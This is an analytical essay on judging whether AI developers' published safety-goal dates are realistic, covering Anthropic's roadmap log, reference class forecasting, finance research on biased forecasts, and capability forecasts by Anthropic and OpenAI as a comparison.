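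A developer could also keep a perfect record by publishing only easy goals. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes its own goals as "ambitious but achievable". The "moderate" confidence in some of them suggests that they aren't all easy, but the first to come due included a report and a decision about which projects to start. Monitoring all its AI development and improving security across the company look much harder, and both goals are still open. The current score may therefore overstate how well Anthropic will do on the roadmap as a whole.

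GovAI's reviewers point out that Anthropic both grades itself and decides what to redact. It does admit some failures, and has since at least October 2024, when it disclosed on its policy page that a round of model evaluations had finished three days past the three-month interval its policy required (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra time had allowed better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months. A company that reports a three-day miss deserves more trust than one that reports none. But small admissions do a company little harm, so they can't show whether Anthropic would be as open about a failure that threatened a major release.

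The redactions protect intellectual property and keep useful details from attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company receive the full version. Some of them might recognize a false claim that a goal was met, which makes an outright lie riskier. Their access protects less against a generous reading of a vague goal, because colleagues can honestly disagree about whether the company "broadly achieved" it.

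Anthropic says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The delay to the secure environment and the retirement of the alignment goal both made the roadmap less demanding, at least for a time, and Anthropic gave a different reason for each. Outsiders can't tell from the log whether inability also played a part, because that depends on what managers knew when they made the changes.

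### The goals still open

The latest entry in the roadmap's log is from 19 October. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 of the policy, from July, is still current.

On 30 November the company's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that overlaps with both open policy goals. It outlines possible legislation that would embed outside evaluators in AI companies and limit the pace of development. Amodei calls this an "early outline". The goal due on 15 December requires a proposal that covers how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence, so the outline alone shouldn't count as meeting it. The goal on the pace of development is hard to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by publicly explaining why it decided against a proposal.

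The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next frontier model. Pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, will start in January instead of November to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. An audit of safety dates alone would not record this decision to postpone a model to give safety work more time.

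The transfer also makes the remaining goals harder to interpret. If some of the 100 employees help to finish the security improvements by July 2027, that won't confirm Anthropic's February 2026 forecast, which didn't assume their help. An auditor should therefore record large changes in staff alongside changes in dates. The security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and in October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security because it is building more of its own infrastructure. Scoring the original and added items separately would show whether the additions made the majority easier or harder to reach.

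Two goals are due on 1 January 2027, and both depend on words open to generous interpretation. The system for investigating attacks must be "effective" with little or no human involvement, and the records of AI development must be "comprehensive". Anthropic could still state before the deadline what would count as meeting each goal. For the investigations, it could choose a set of past attacks that its staff have already analysed and state what share the system must explain correctly without help.

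## What base rate should a new safety forecast be compared with?

Before a safeguard is due, an outsider can judge whether its planned date is realistic by examining the developer's plan or by looking at how similar work turned out. The base rate is how often, and by how much, similar work ran late. Reference class forecasting uses it to correct the date. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) explains that the method estimates a new project's outcome from the results of comparable finished projects, without trying to predict the particular events that will delay it.

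### From past delays to a new date

For a date, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Calculate the slippage ratio of each project.
3. Decide how large a risk of lateness is acceptable.
4. Find the ratio that leaves only that share of past projects above it, and multiply the new forecast by it.

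Suppose ten earlier safeguards had slippage ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 5.0. Eight of the ten had ratios of 2.5 or less, so a developer that wants 80% certainty should multiply its 6-month estimate by 2.5 and announce 15 months.

| Certainty wanted | Ratio | 6 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 9 months |
| 80% | 2.5 | 15 months |
| 90% | 3.0 | 18 months |

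The hypothetical developer that forecast 6 months and took 15 is unremarkable in this class, because three of the ten projects had a ratio at least as high. But only two of the ten finished by their original date, so anyone with these figures could have said in January that the developer had about a 20% chance of finishing in 6 months.

Ten projects are too few for a precise answer. If the new project comes from the same class, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 gaps below, between and above the ten results. Eight of those gaps are below 2.5, so the real certainty is about 73%. A single project can also change the answer. Without the one at 2.5, the developer would need the next ratio, 3.0, and would announce 18 months.

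In their 2009 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a longer version that gives some weight to the developer's own plan. The forecaster starts with the average duration in the class, A, and the developer's estimate, E. The forecaster then judges the correlation, r, between past estimates of this kind and actual results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected forecast is A + r(E − A). If similar safeguards took 14 months on average, the developer estimates 6 months and r is 0.5, the corrected forecast is 10 months. If such estimates had no predictive value, r would be 0 and the forecast would be 14 months.

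### How the answer changes with the class

Every project belongs to many classes with different base rates, which is known as the reference class problem. For example, a new filter that blocks requests for help with weapons is a software project, a research project and a project at one particular company. Forecasters call it "reference class tennis" when each side in an argument keeps proposing the class that supports its case.

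*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) reviewed 61 studies of the method and collected average overruns for several types of project. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) collected them from earlier studies of software. Most of those studies report averages, so the table applies the average ratio in each class to a forecast of 6 months.

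| Class | Average ratio | 6 months becomes | Weakness as a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 software systems at 23 organisations | 1.22 | 7.3 months | Mostly systems for ordinary business use |
| Transport projects | 1.23 | 7.4 months | Physical construction |
| Dams | 1.45 | 8.7 months | Physical construction |
| Anthropic's six finished roadmap goals | 1.45 | 8.7 months | One goal caused nearly all the delay |
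| Students' theses | 1.64 | 9.8 months | One person's work, with no product launch |
| Hydroelectric power | 1.74 | 10.4 months | Physical construction |
| 106 software projects at one company | 2.0 | 12 months | A single company |

Estimates from two software classes differ by almost five months. Those from dams and hydroelectric plants, which are overlapping classes, differ by nearly two months. But every average in the table is above 1, so someone can doubt the 6-month forecast without deciding which class is best.

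However, an average can be a poor guide to a typical project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' own data covered 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with usable figures on cost overruns for 4,677. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but a long tail of extreme overruns raised the mean cost to 1.8 times the estimate. The worst was a customisation job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. An honest manager of such projects could be right about the typical one and still expose the company to a disastrous overrun.

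Delays had a thinner tail than costs. Among the 962 projects with data on time, the late ones fitted a power law. Under that fit, the share of projects with a ratio above x, among those above 1.08, is (x/1.08)^−2.3, or about 15% for a ratio of 2.5 and 3% for a ratio of 5. So the 15-month safeguard would be among the worst 15% or so of late IT projects, although it looked ordinary among the ten invented ones. The real tail may be thicker, because companies that keep good records and agree to share them are probably better managed than most, and the data left out cancelled projects.

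Cancelled projects matter even more in research. About 40% of the teams that Seymour Fox compared with Kahneman's textbook team never finished. With a failure rate that high, no multiplier on the predicted schedule gives 80% certainty of finishing on time, because four projects in ten would miss any deadline. Most drugs that enter human trials also never reach the market, so drug development may be a good comparison for an alignment method that nobody yet knows will work. It provides a chance of success as well as a likely delay, so a forecast for such a method should include the chance that it fails.

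Predictions about self-driving cars seem closer to AI safety forecasts, because they also concern machine learning in open-ended conditions. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 1.6. The ratio is higher if Brin meant people in most cities. Famous predictions are a biased sample, because critics remember the boldest failures. To build a fair reference class, a researcher would have to collect every dated prediction made in some period, including the dull ones that came true.

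A developer's own past goals involve the relevant people and kind of work, but there are few of them. Five of Anthropic's six finished roadmap goals took no longer than forecast, so adjusting a 6-month forecast by that record would leave it at 6 months for 80% certainty. For 90% certainty, it would become 25 months, because the adjustment would depend entirely on the one late goal, which took 4.2 times as long as forecast.

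The same kind of project can have very different base rates in different places. In a study of Swedish transport projects, Chapman found that roads typically cost 2.7% more than estimated, while the average for roads in Flyvbjerg's 2002 study was 20.4%. Choosing the reference class after a delay would let a developer make almost any date look reasonable, or a critic make it look absurd. Both can limit this by naming several classes before the due date and publishing the results for all of them. They can also test which class would have best predicted the outcomes of older forecasts.

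### How well the method has worked

Britain tested the method on a large scale. Since 2004, its Department for Transport has required planners to increase their cost estimates by an "uplift", a percentage based on past overruns. Flyvbjerg helped calculate the first uplifts. For roads, he used 172 finished projects and found that planners needed to add 15% for an even chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. For railways, the uplifts were 40% and 57%.

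The first recorded use was in Edinburgh, where promoters had estimated in 2004 that a tram line would cost about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for risk and optimism. Consultants reviewing the plan applied the official uplifts to the base cost of £255 million and calculated that the budget should be £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, or £400 million for an 80% chance. They warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts assumed a more advanced plan. The line that opened in 2014 cost about £628 million in 2004 prices. It combined parts of two planned routes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the correction was in the right direction and probably too small.

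*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares 107 large projects in Britain and the United States, and is the broadest evidence from actual use of the method. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the method became mandatory to 5% afterwards. Britain also beat its target for the share of projects finished within budget by 12%, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short by 17%. Park took the earlier British figure from a government review because the original records no longer existed. The two countries were not randomly assigned to their methods, so other changes in British planning may also have contributed.

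Part of this improvement comes simply from setting higher budgets. A road that costs £130 million is 30% over a budget of £100 million but slightly under a budget of £132 million, even if the builders do nothing differently. More realistic budgets still help the people who approve them. Similarly, a developer that announces 15 months instead of 6 for a safeguard won't finish it any sooner, but a regulator will know to arrange other protection for those 15 months.

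Smaller evaluations of reference class forecasting are mostly favourable. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tried four nested classes on one construction project, from construction in general down to finishing work in offices. Reference class forecasting was more accurate than two standard methods, extrapolating from the cost of work already done and simulating many possible outcomes, but a single project can't show how often that would be true. A study of 420 Turkish building projects found that the method could improve the accuracy of cost forecasts. The same researchers found in a separate study that it gave the best forecasts early in a project, while statistical models did better once the design was complete. A researcher found no clear reason to adopt it for transport in Iceland, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate.

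Park also collects objections from critics of the method, including Themsen (2019). Past data may be poor, or the future may differ from the past. Planners who expect an official to raise their estimates may submit lower ones. Managers are also more likely to spend a project's reserve if it is generous. A team given 15 months for a 6-month plan might likewise let the work expand. The developer could guard against this by keeping 6 months as the team's target and publishing 15 as its forecast.

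There is much less evidence on reference class forecasting for dates than for costs. Park notes that the British Treasury requires the method for costs, durations and benefits, but the Department for Transport applies it only to costs. So the method's best-known success doesn't directly show that it would improve forecasts of when a safeguard will be ready.

### Is AI safety too new for a reference class?

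A developer might object that nobody has built a comparable safeguard before. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested how often such claims are true. They asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Fifty-nine gave a score of seven or more. The researchers then searched a larger database and, for each of those 59 projects, found an earlier or simultaneous project of a similar kind in the same organisation or industry.

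One manager gave the maximum score to installing a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic. The company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites, but never in that country. People can mistake what is new to them for something new to the world, so a developer may sincerely believe that its safeguard has no precedent. The developer may also stress novelty on purpose, because funders like new ideas.

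Managers who considered their projects more unique also had larger cost overruns, by about five percentage points for each point on the scale. The researchers think this belief stops managers from learning from other projects. However, they interviewed the managers after the projects had ended, and a manager whose project had gone far over budget might decide in hindsight that it had been unusual. They also found no relation between perceived uniqueness and delay in the 108 projects with schedule data. For forecasts of safety dates, the study is therefore good evidence that people overstate novelty, but not that overstating it causes delays.

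Flyvbjerg argues in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) that projects can differ physically and still be statistically similar, which is all a statistical prediction needs. But this argument works only if we already know that the new project belongs with the others. Five of the 59 IT projects, for example, helped banks comply with regulations, and other banks were doing the same work at the same time. A method for detecting deception inside an AI model has no such obvious projects to compare it with. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that choosing a reference class becomes harder when the technology is unfamiliar.

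Even a loosely related reference class can set a minimum for a risk estimate. When Sweden had to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear power stations, almost no country had carried out such a programme. A consultants' report put the risk of extra costs below that of ordinary roads and railways. A Swedish official thought this made no sense, since builders had far more experience with roads, and proposed using the transport figures as a floor and assuming that the real risk was higher. Flyvbjerg, who had first said he couldn't help, supplied the data, and Sweden adopted the approach.

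A safeguard that requires both ordinary software and new research should usually carry at least as much risk of delay as ordinary software alone. If a developer announces a date with less room for delay than a routine IT project gets, the developer should explain why research makes the work more predictable.

Another approach is to split the project into parts that have precedents, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues recommend in *The Uniqueness Trap*. A new filter might require training data, a classifier, tests by outside attackers and a connection to the company's servers. A developer has probably done each of these before, but adding up separate forecasts for them may miss delays that spread from one part to another. If the outside attackers defeat the classifier, for instance, the team may have to collect new data, retrain the classifier and repeat the tests. The 2022 study of IT costs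 simulated this effect with 300 software components. Most had few or no links to others, but one affected 75 of them. Problems could spread along the links, and the simulated projects had a long tail of overruns like the real ones.

### Does AI-assisted research make old base rates obsolete?

AI now does much of the work of building AI, so a base rate from 2023 projects might overstate how long a safeguard would take in 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, measures how much the company's coding agents contribute to research. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

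These are large gains in seven months, but they varied by type of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. A safeguard that must run inside that code may therefore benefit less than one that needs many experiments. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In an earlier post, from September, it cautioned that bottlenecks probably make overall progress slower than its activity measures suggest.

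Bottlenecks limit how much time agents can save. Suppose a safeguard takes 5 months of coding and experiments, plus 10 months of outside testing, legal review and decisions by managers. Agents that do the coding and experiments five times as fast would cut the project from 15 months to 11, a saving of 27%. Even infinitely fast agents would save only a third.

But faster work doesn't necessarily change the slippage ratio, because developers know about their own tools and will shorten their forecasts too. If a project was forecast to take 6 months and would have taken 15, and AI halves both figures, the forecast becomes 3 months, the project takes 7.5, and the ratio is still 2.5. An old ratio becomes too pessimistic only if AI shortens the work by more than forecasters expect. If they expect too much from AI, the ratio will rise. For example, if a developer halves the 6-month forecast because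 it plans to use agents, but the agents save only 27% of the 15 months, the project takes 11 months instead of the forecast 3, a ratio of 3.7.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in IT cost overruns between 2002 and 2014, even though tools improved over that period. But those tools improved much more slowly than AI is improving now, so forecasters had more time to adjust to them. There are also signs that AI can beat expectations. Anthropic finished its automated attacker well ahead of schedule, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" on time. However, both companies judged their own success, and two cases can't establish a new base rate.

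The effect probably also depends on whether an agent can check its own work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. It argues that earlier evaluations mostly measured progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, while much research requires people to judge which ideas are promising and when to abandon them. This distinction is useful for safety work, although two papers are a small sample and agents are improving quickly. An agent can test a filter by trying thousands of known attacks and counting the failures, but it can't test a claim that interpretability detects most problems in the same way, because nobody has a complete list of the problems.

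Forecasters should therefore give more weight to recent projects and keep separate classes for work that agents can check and work that they can't. Each class will then have fewer cases, at least for a few years, so forecasters will need wider ranges around their dates.

### Why an ordinary delay doesn't prove honesty

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method helps when planners are deceiving people. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential there, because such planners don't want accurate forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it could reduce deliberate bias too, if independent agencies did the checking. The two views are compatible if the men had different users in mind. A developer that wants to mislead won't correct its own date, but a regulator can correct it without knowing why it was too early.

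The corrected date can't reveal the developer's motive, because a sincere optimist and a liar who both announce 6 months get the same multiplier and therefore the same corrected date. A typical delay doesn't show that a developer was honest either. The past forecasts in a class may themselves include deliberate understatements, as researchers believe those for railways did. If half the developers in the invented class had lied about their dates, a new liar's delay would look normal. An honest developer could also have a ratio of 5 through bad luck, since a long-tailed class occasionally produces such delays.

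A base rate is more informative about the developer's grounds. If the developer knew that only two of ten similar projects had finished on time, it needed a reason to expect to do better. It may have had a good one, such as a working prototype that had passed most of its tests in January. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends that planners reduce an uplift only on objective evidence, since otherwise their optimism may return. A prototype with dated test results would meet that standard, but confidence in an unusually talented team would not unless the team had a record of finishing on time.

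## Who gains from an optimistic safety forecast, and does the error follow the gain?

A base rate can show that a date is too early, but not why the developer announced it. Incentive analysis looks for the reason in what the speaker stood to gain. If forecasts are most wrong where an early date pays best, the speaker's interests are probably affecting them. The method takes five questions:

1. Who hears the forecast?
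2. Which of their decisions depends on it?
3. What does the speaker gain if they decide as the speaker hopes?
4. How easily can they check it?
5. What does it cost the speaker if they find out that the speaker didn't believe it?

### Five audiences for one date

The hypothetical developer that said a safeguard would be ready in 6 months was addressing several audiences, and each gave it a different reason to name an early date.

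| Audience | Decision | Gain from an early date | Ease of checking | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to buy shares, and at what price | Cheaper capital | Low, except for large investors who can ask questions | Lawsuits, a lower share price |
| Regulators | Whether to write a rule or allow a release | No new rule, an earlier launch | High if the law lets them demand documents | Stricter rules, possibly fines |
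| Customers | Whether to buy now or wait | Sales that might go to a rival | Low until they can test the safeguard | Lost contracts |
| Recruits | Which job to take | Easier hiring | Low before they join, high afterwards | Resignations |
| Staff | Whether to stay, and whether to object to a release | Less resistance | High for those on the project | Lost trust, leaks |

In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, Anthropic offers shares to the public for the first time, and some existing shareholders plan to sell theirs too. The company and these shareholders would benefit directly if investors valued Anthropic more highly. But most investors would probably care about a late safeguard only if it delayed a product or led to a lawsuit, so the incentive to be optimistic may be weaker for safety dates than for revenue forecasts.

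The incentive to impress recruits is better documented. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hired joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. These were practices Anthropic was already known for, but a promised safeguard could attract people in the same way. Lying about one would be risky, because people who join because of safety are likely to notice when the safeguard is missing.

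A developer may benefit from sounding generally reassuring to regulators. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That is a reason to check those companies' forecast dates for safeguards carefully, although an executive can oppose a bill and still sincerely expect a safeguard to be ready by the forecast date.

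### When deliberate bias should be largest

In a simple model of how these incentives combine, a developer announces a date b months earlier than it expects and gains g for each of those months. With probability p, somebody exposes the exaggeration and the developer loses c × b², because people forgive a small exaggeration more readily than a large one. The expected profit is gb − pcb², which is highest when b = g/(2pc).

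If g is $2 million, c is $0.5 million and p is 50%, the most profitable exaggeration is 4 months. If the chance of exposure falls to 25%, it is 8 months. Deliberate bias should therefore be larger when:

- more money or approval depends on the forecast, which raises g
- the forecast is hard to check, which lowers p
- the speaker may have left by the due date, which lowers c for that person.

However, the same event can raise both the gain and the penalty. If a share sale doubles g but quadruples c, the most profitable exaggeration falls from 4 months to 2. Because of the penalty, the bias is not necessarily largest where the most money is at stake.

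The prediction about departing speakers probably fits managers better than founders. After Anthropic's share sale, its co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they can expect to still be there when the company's forecast dates arrive. A team leader who plans to move to another company in the spring has less to lose if a forecast for the autumn proves wrong.

### How finance researchers tested the predictions

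Company managers often forecast their company's earnings, and the accounts later show how wrong the forecasts were. This has given finance researchers thousands of forecasts to compare with managers' incentives.

One of the main tests is Rogers and Stocken's *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, a 2002 working paper published in a journal in 2005. They collected the first forecast of annual earnings per share that each company issued for each year from 1996 to 2000, which gave them 955 forecasts from 600 companies, made on average 191 days before the end of the financial year. They measured the error as forecast earnings minus reported earnings, divided by the share price, so a positive error meant that the manager had been too optimistic.

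They then chose two situations in which managers have opposite incentives. Managers of a company close to bankruptcy want the board and shareholders to keep them on, so they gain from optimism. Managers in an industry dominated by a few companies want to discourage newcomers, so they gain from making the business look less profitable. To estimate how hard each forecast was to check, Rogers and Stocken combined five signs that a company's earnings were difficult to predict, such as disagreement among analysts.

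Both predictions held. As earnings became harder to predict, distressed companies' forecasts became more optimistic relative to healthy companies' forecasts, and forecasts in concentrated industries became more pessimistic relative to those in other industries. The pessimism is especially useful evidence because the planning fallacy can't explain why managers would be more pessimistic where they benefit from it.

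The error in a company's previous forecast did not significantly predict the error in its next one, though more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier forecast to compare with. All the variables together explained about 27% of the variation in errors, so someone who knew a manager's incentives would still know little about whether a particular forecast was too high.

The main weakness is that Rogers and Stocken used the difficulty of predicting earnings to measure how hard a forecast is to check. But unpredictable earnings also leave a sincere manager more room for wishful thinking. A distressed company's manager might exaggerate because nobody can catch it, or might believe in a recovery because nothing clearly rules it out, and the error in the study's data would be the same.

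They did not test whether managers exaggerate before raising money. Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had already found that forecasts were unbiased in that situation, where the threat of lawsuits is severe, as the model predicts if penalties rise along with the gain. According to strategy+business, other researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the optimism of a company's earnings announcement was associated with a 75.9% increase in its likelihood of being sued. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, may therefore be more careful about what it tells investors than about what its executives say in interviews.

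Investors partly corrected for the optimism in managers' earnings forecasts. They discounted forecasts that were above analysts' expectations by roughly the right amount, but at first they didn't discount forecasts that were below expectations, even though these were on average about as over-optimistic. Prices adjusted over the next 30 trading days. People may make the same mistake with safety forecasts, trusting a developer's new date too much because admitting a delay makes the developer seem candid.

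Stocken was cautious about applying the results to the law that protects companies' forecasts. He told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that one should be very careful about generalising from such a small study.

In *Forecasting without Consequence?*, Cassell, Huang and Sanchez (2013) compared chief executives' forecasts in their last year before retirement with the same executives' earlier ones. In the last year, the executives issued more forecasts of future earnings, and these were more optimistic. Compliance Week reports that the bias was two and a half times as large. Because the study compared each executive with themselves, a naturally optimistic personality can't explain the change. The effect was stronger for executives with more shares and options, and weaker where large institutions owned more of the company and could monitor it. The difference monitoring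 made is hard to explain by sincere admiration for the company they were handing over, though some executives may have felt it.

Finance research also supports the explanation that the optimism is sincere. According to the University of Iowa's description of a study by Paul Hribar and colleagues, overconfident chief executives were more likely to volunteer earnings forecasts, and their forecasts tended to be too optimistic. If the same is true in AI, the executives who publicly offer dates may be more confident than those who stay silent, and the published forecasts would be too early even if nobody lied.

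Safety forecasts are harder to test than earnings forecasts because independent auditors check a company's accounts, while an AI developer often decides for itself whether a safeguard is ready. Even with audits, some managers adjust reported earnings to match their forecasts. A developer might similarly drop a safeguard requirement to meet the date it forecast.

### Capability forecasts as a comparison

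One way to separate general optimism from self-interest is to compare a developer's safety forecasts with its forecasts of what its AI will be able to do. Two capability forecasts are now old enough to check.

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fortune, 2025). He added that in 12 months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic, and it was far too early for the software industry as a whole. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put AI's share at about 20% to 40% in most other businesses.

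Anthropic itself is a more favourable test. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, graded the forecast after about seven months. The later figures come from an estimate in Fortune (2026) by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, and from two official disclosures. The first is a company report, covered in iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), and the second is the amended filing for the share sale, covered in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

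| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei, speaking publicly |
| October 2025 | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Amodei, in an interview |
| October 2025 | About 50% of the code that Anthropic merges | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny, on social media |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic's report |
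| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's filing |

If the share passed 90% between May and September 2026, the forecast took 14 to 18 months to come true, 2.3 to 3 times the longest period Amodei had allowed. He was right that the share would rise, and it rose very fast, from single digits when Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025. But his date was off by more than most of Anthropic's safety dates were.

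The informal figures were also higher than the official ones. Cherny's "pretty much 100%" came four months before an official figure of just over 80%. Redwood Research's author gives more weight to precise claims in Anthropic's system cards than to Amodei's spontaneous remarks, because more mechanisms prevent false statements in the cards. The table is consistent with that view and with the prediction that bias shrinks as the penalty for being caught rises. An innocent explanation is that the speakers were counting different things. Redwood Research estimated that the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if it included any useful code, such as single-use scripts.

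OpenAI's capability forecast did better. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Altman had a reason to impress investors, because OpenAI had completed a restructuring that day which gave it new ways to raise capital (*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). Yet OpenAI met the date, at least by its own measurements.

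OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits "under human direction", but "intern-level" could also have meant something more independent. OpenAI did not miss its date despite the large incentive it had on the day of the forecast, though a flexible goal is easier to meet.

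So far, the comparison doesn't show that safety dates slip while capability dates hold, and at Anthropic the opposite happened. The median slippage ratio was 0.96 for its finished roadmap goals, against at least 2.3 for the forecast about code. But the roadmap goals were written plans that managers could move staff to meet, while the code forecast was an interview remark about a trend. OpenAI's 2023 goal for aligning superintelligent AI isn't due yet, so there is no finished safety forecast of similar importance to compare with the intern forecast. A fair test would need dozens of forecasts matched by speaker, setting, length and precision.

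Suppose such a test found a slippage ratio of 2.5 for a developer's safety forecasts and 1.1 for its capability forecasts. Some of the possible explanations don't involve bad faith:

- Safety problems may be harder. OpenAI writes that it can't assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. A safeguard that would have worked for the model of January may not work for the model of July.
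- The developer may have given capability projects more people and computing power. It would then have made a choice about priorities, which its forecasts should have taken into account.
- Capability teams may get faster feedback, and so learn to forecast better.

If the developer's safety work runs late because safety is harder, academic researchers who work on similar problems with no product to launch should run late by about as much. If their ratio were 1.3 instead of 2.5, difficulty would explain only a small part of the gap. Like selection, difficulty is also a better excuse for early misses than for later ones.

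Capability forecasts are also an imperfect control because developers gain from exaggerating them too. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive to imply that AI progress was fast and that his prediction had come true. If a developer exaggerates both kinds of forecast by the same amount, the comparison will show no difference and the developer will look honest. A better control would be forecasts of when the developer will finish work that doesn't impress outsiders, such as replacing the payroll system.

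### When developers gain from alarm

Incentive analysis works best when everyone agrees which error would help the speaker. With AI safety this is often unclear, because developers can gain from bad news. A warning that AI will soon be dangerous is also a claim that the company's AI will soon be powerful. The blog rentierdigital makes this charge against an Anthropic paper on AI that helps to build AI, arguing that its warning doubles as a product catalogue. That is a critic's interpretation, not evidence of Anthropic's intent. But some statements can plainly appeal to two audiences. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that AI would soon drastically accelerate progress. Investors could read this as a sign of growth, and regulators as a sign of danger.

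OpenAI published its evidence of faster research the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration posed new dangers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such rules can help a leading company if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, but they also constrain the leader, so his call for them doesn't show that he expected OpenAI to benefit.

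Developers can also gain by naming a date they expect to beat. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) studies a pattern in which analysts start with optimistic earnings forecasts and lower them until the company can beat them. The paper links this pattern to companies and managers about to sell shares. An AI developer that announces a late date and delivers early would look reliable in the same way.

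If the hypothetical developer privately expects a safeguard in 15 months, it might announce 6 months to win customers, 18 to look punctual, or 30 to persuade a regulator that the whole industry should slow down. A critic who waits for the result can find a motive for any of these dates. Amodei made a similar point when he defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. He listed steps that he said had cost the company commercially, including strict filters on biology and support for a California safety law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him as noting that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agreed that the steps were costly but thought that other considerations had forced some of them.

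Incentive analysis is a test only if the critic says before the due date which way the error should go. It would also help to compare what a developer tells different audiences at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in its prospectus and mentions existential risk only briefly, while Amodei's essays are full of warnings. This fits a company that adjusts its message to its audience. But a prospectus follows its own conventions and is shaped by lawyers, and a company can change its emphasis without changing its beliefs. Two different dates for the same safeguard would be much stronger evidence. If a developer told customers July and, in the same week, told a regulator the following April, it could hardly have thought both dates the most likely.

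### Why a link between error and gain doesn't prove lying

Suppose an AI developer's predicted dates for meeting its safety goals are earliest when a funding round is approaching, when the goal is vague, and when the manager making the forecast is about to leave. This would be good evidence that interests affect its forecasts. It would be weaker evidence of lying, because self-deception could also explain all three results. People deceive themselves more when the reward is larger, a vague goal leaves more ways to interpret the evidence as good, and a manager who is leaving may stop looking for problems that somebody else will have to solve.

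Changing the penalty may distinguish self-deception from deliberate misrepresentation better than changing the gain. Suppose a regulator announces that it will compare safety forecasts with results and fine developers for unsupported dates. The next day, with no new work or information, a developer moves its forecast date for a safeguard from July to the following April. A manager who had been hiding the later date could make that change at once, while a self-deceived manager would more likely keep the July date, at least until somebody reviewed the plan.

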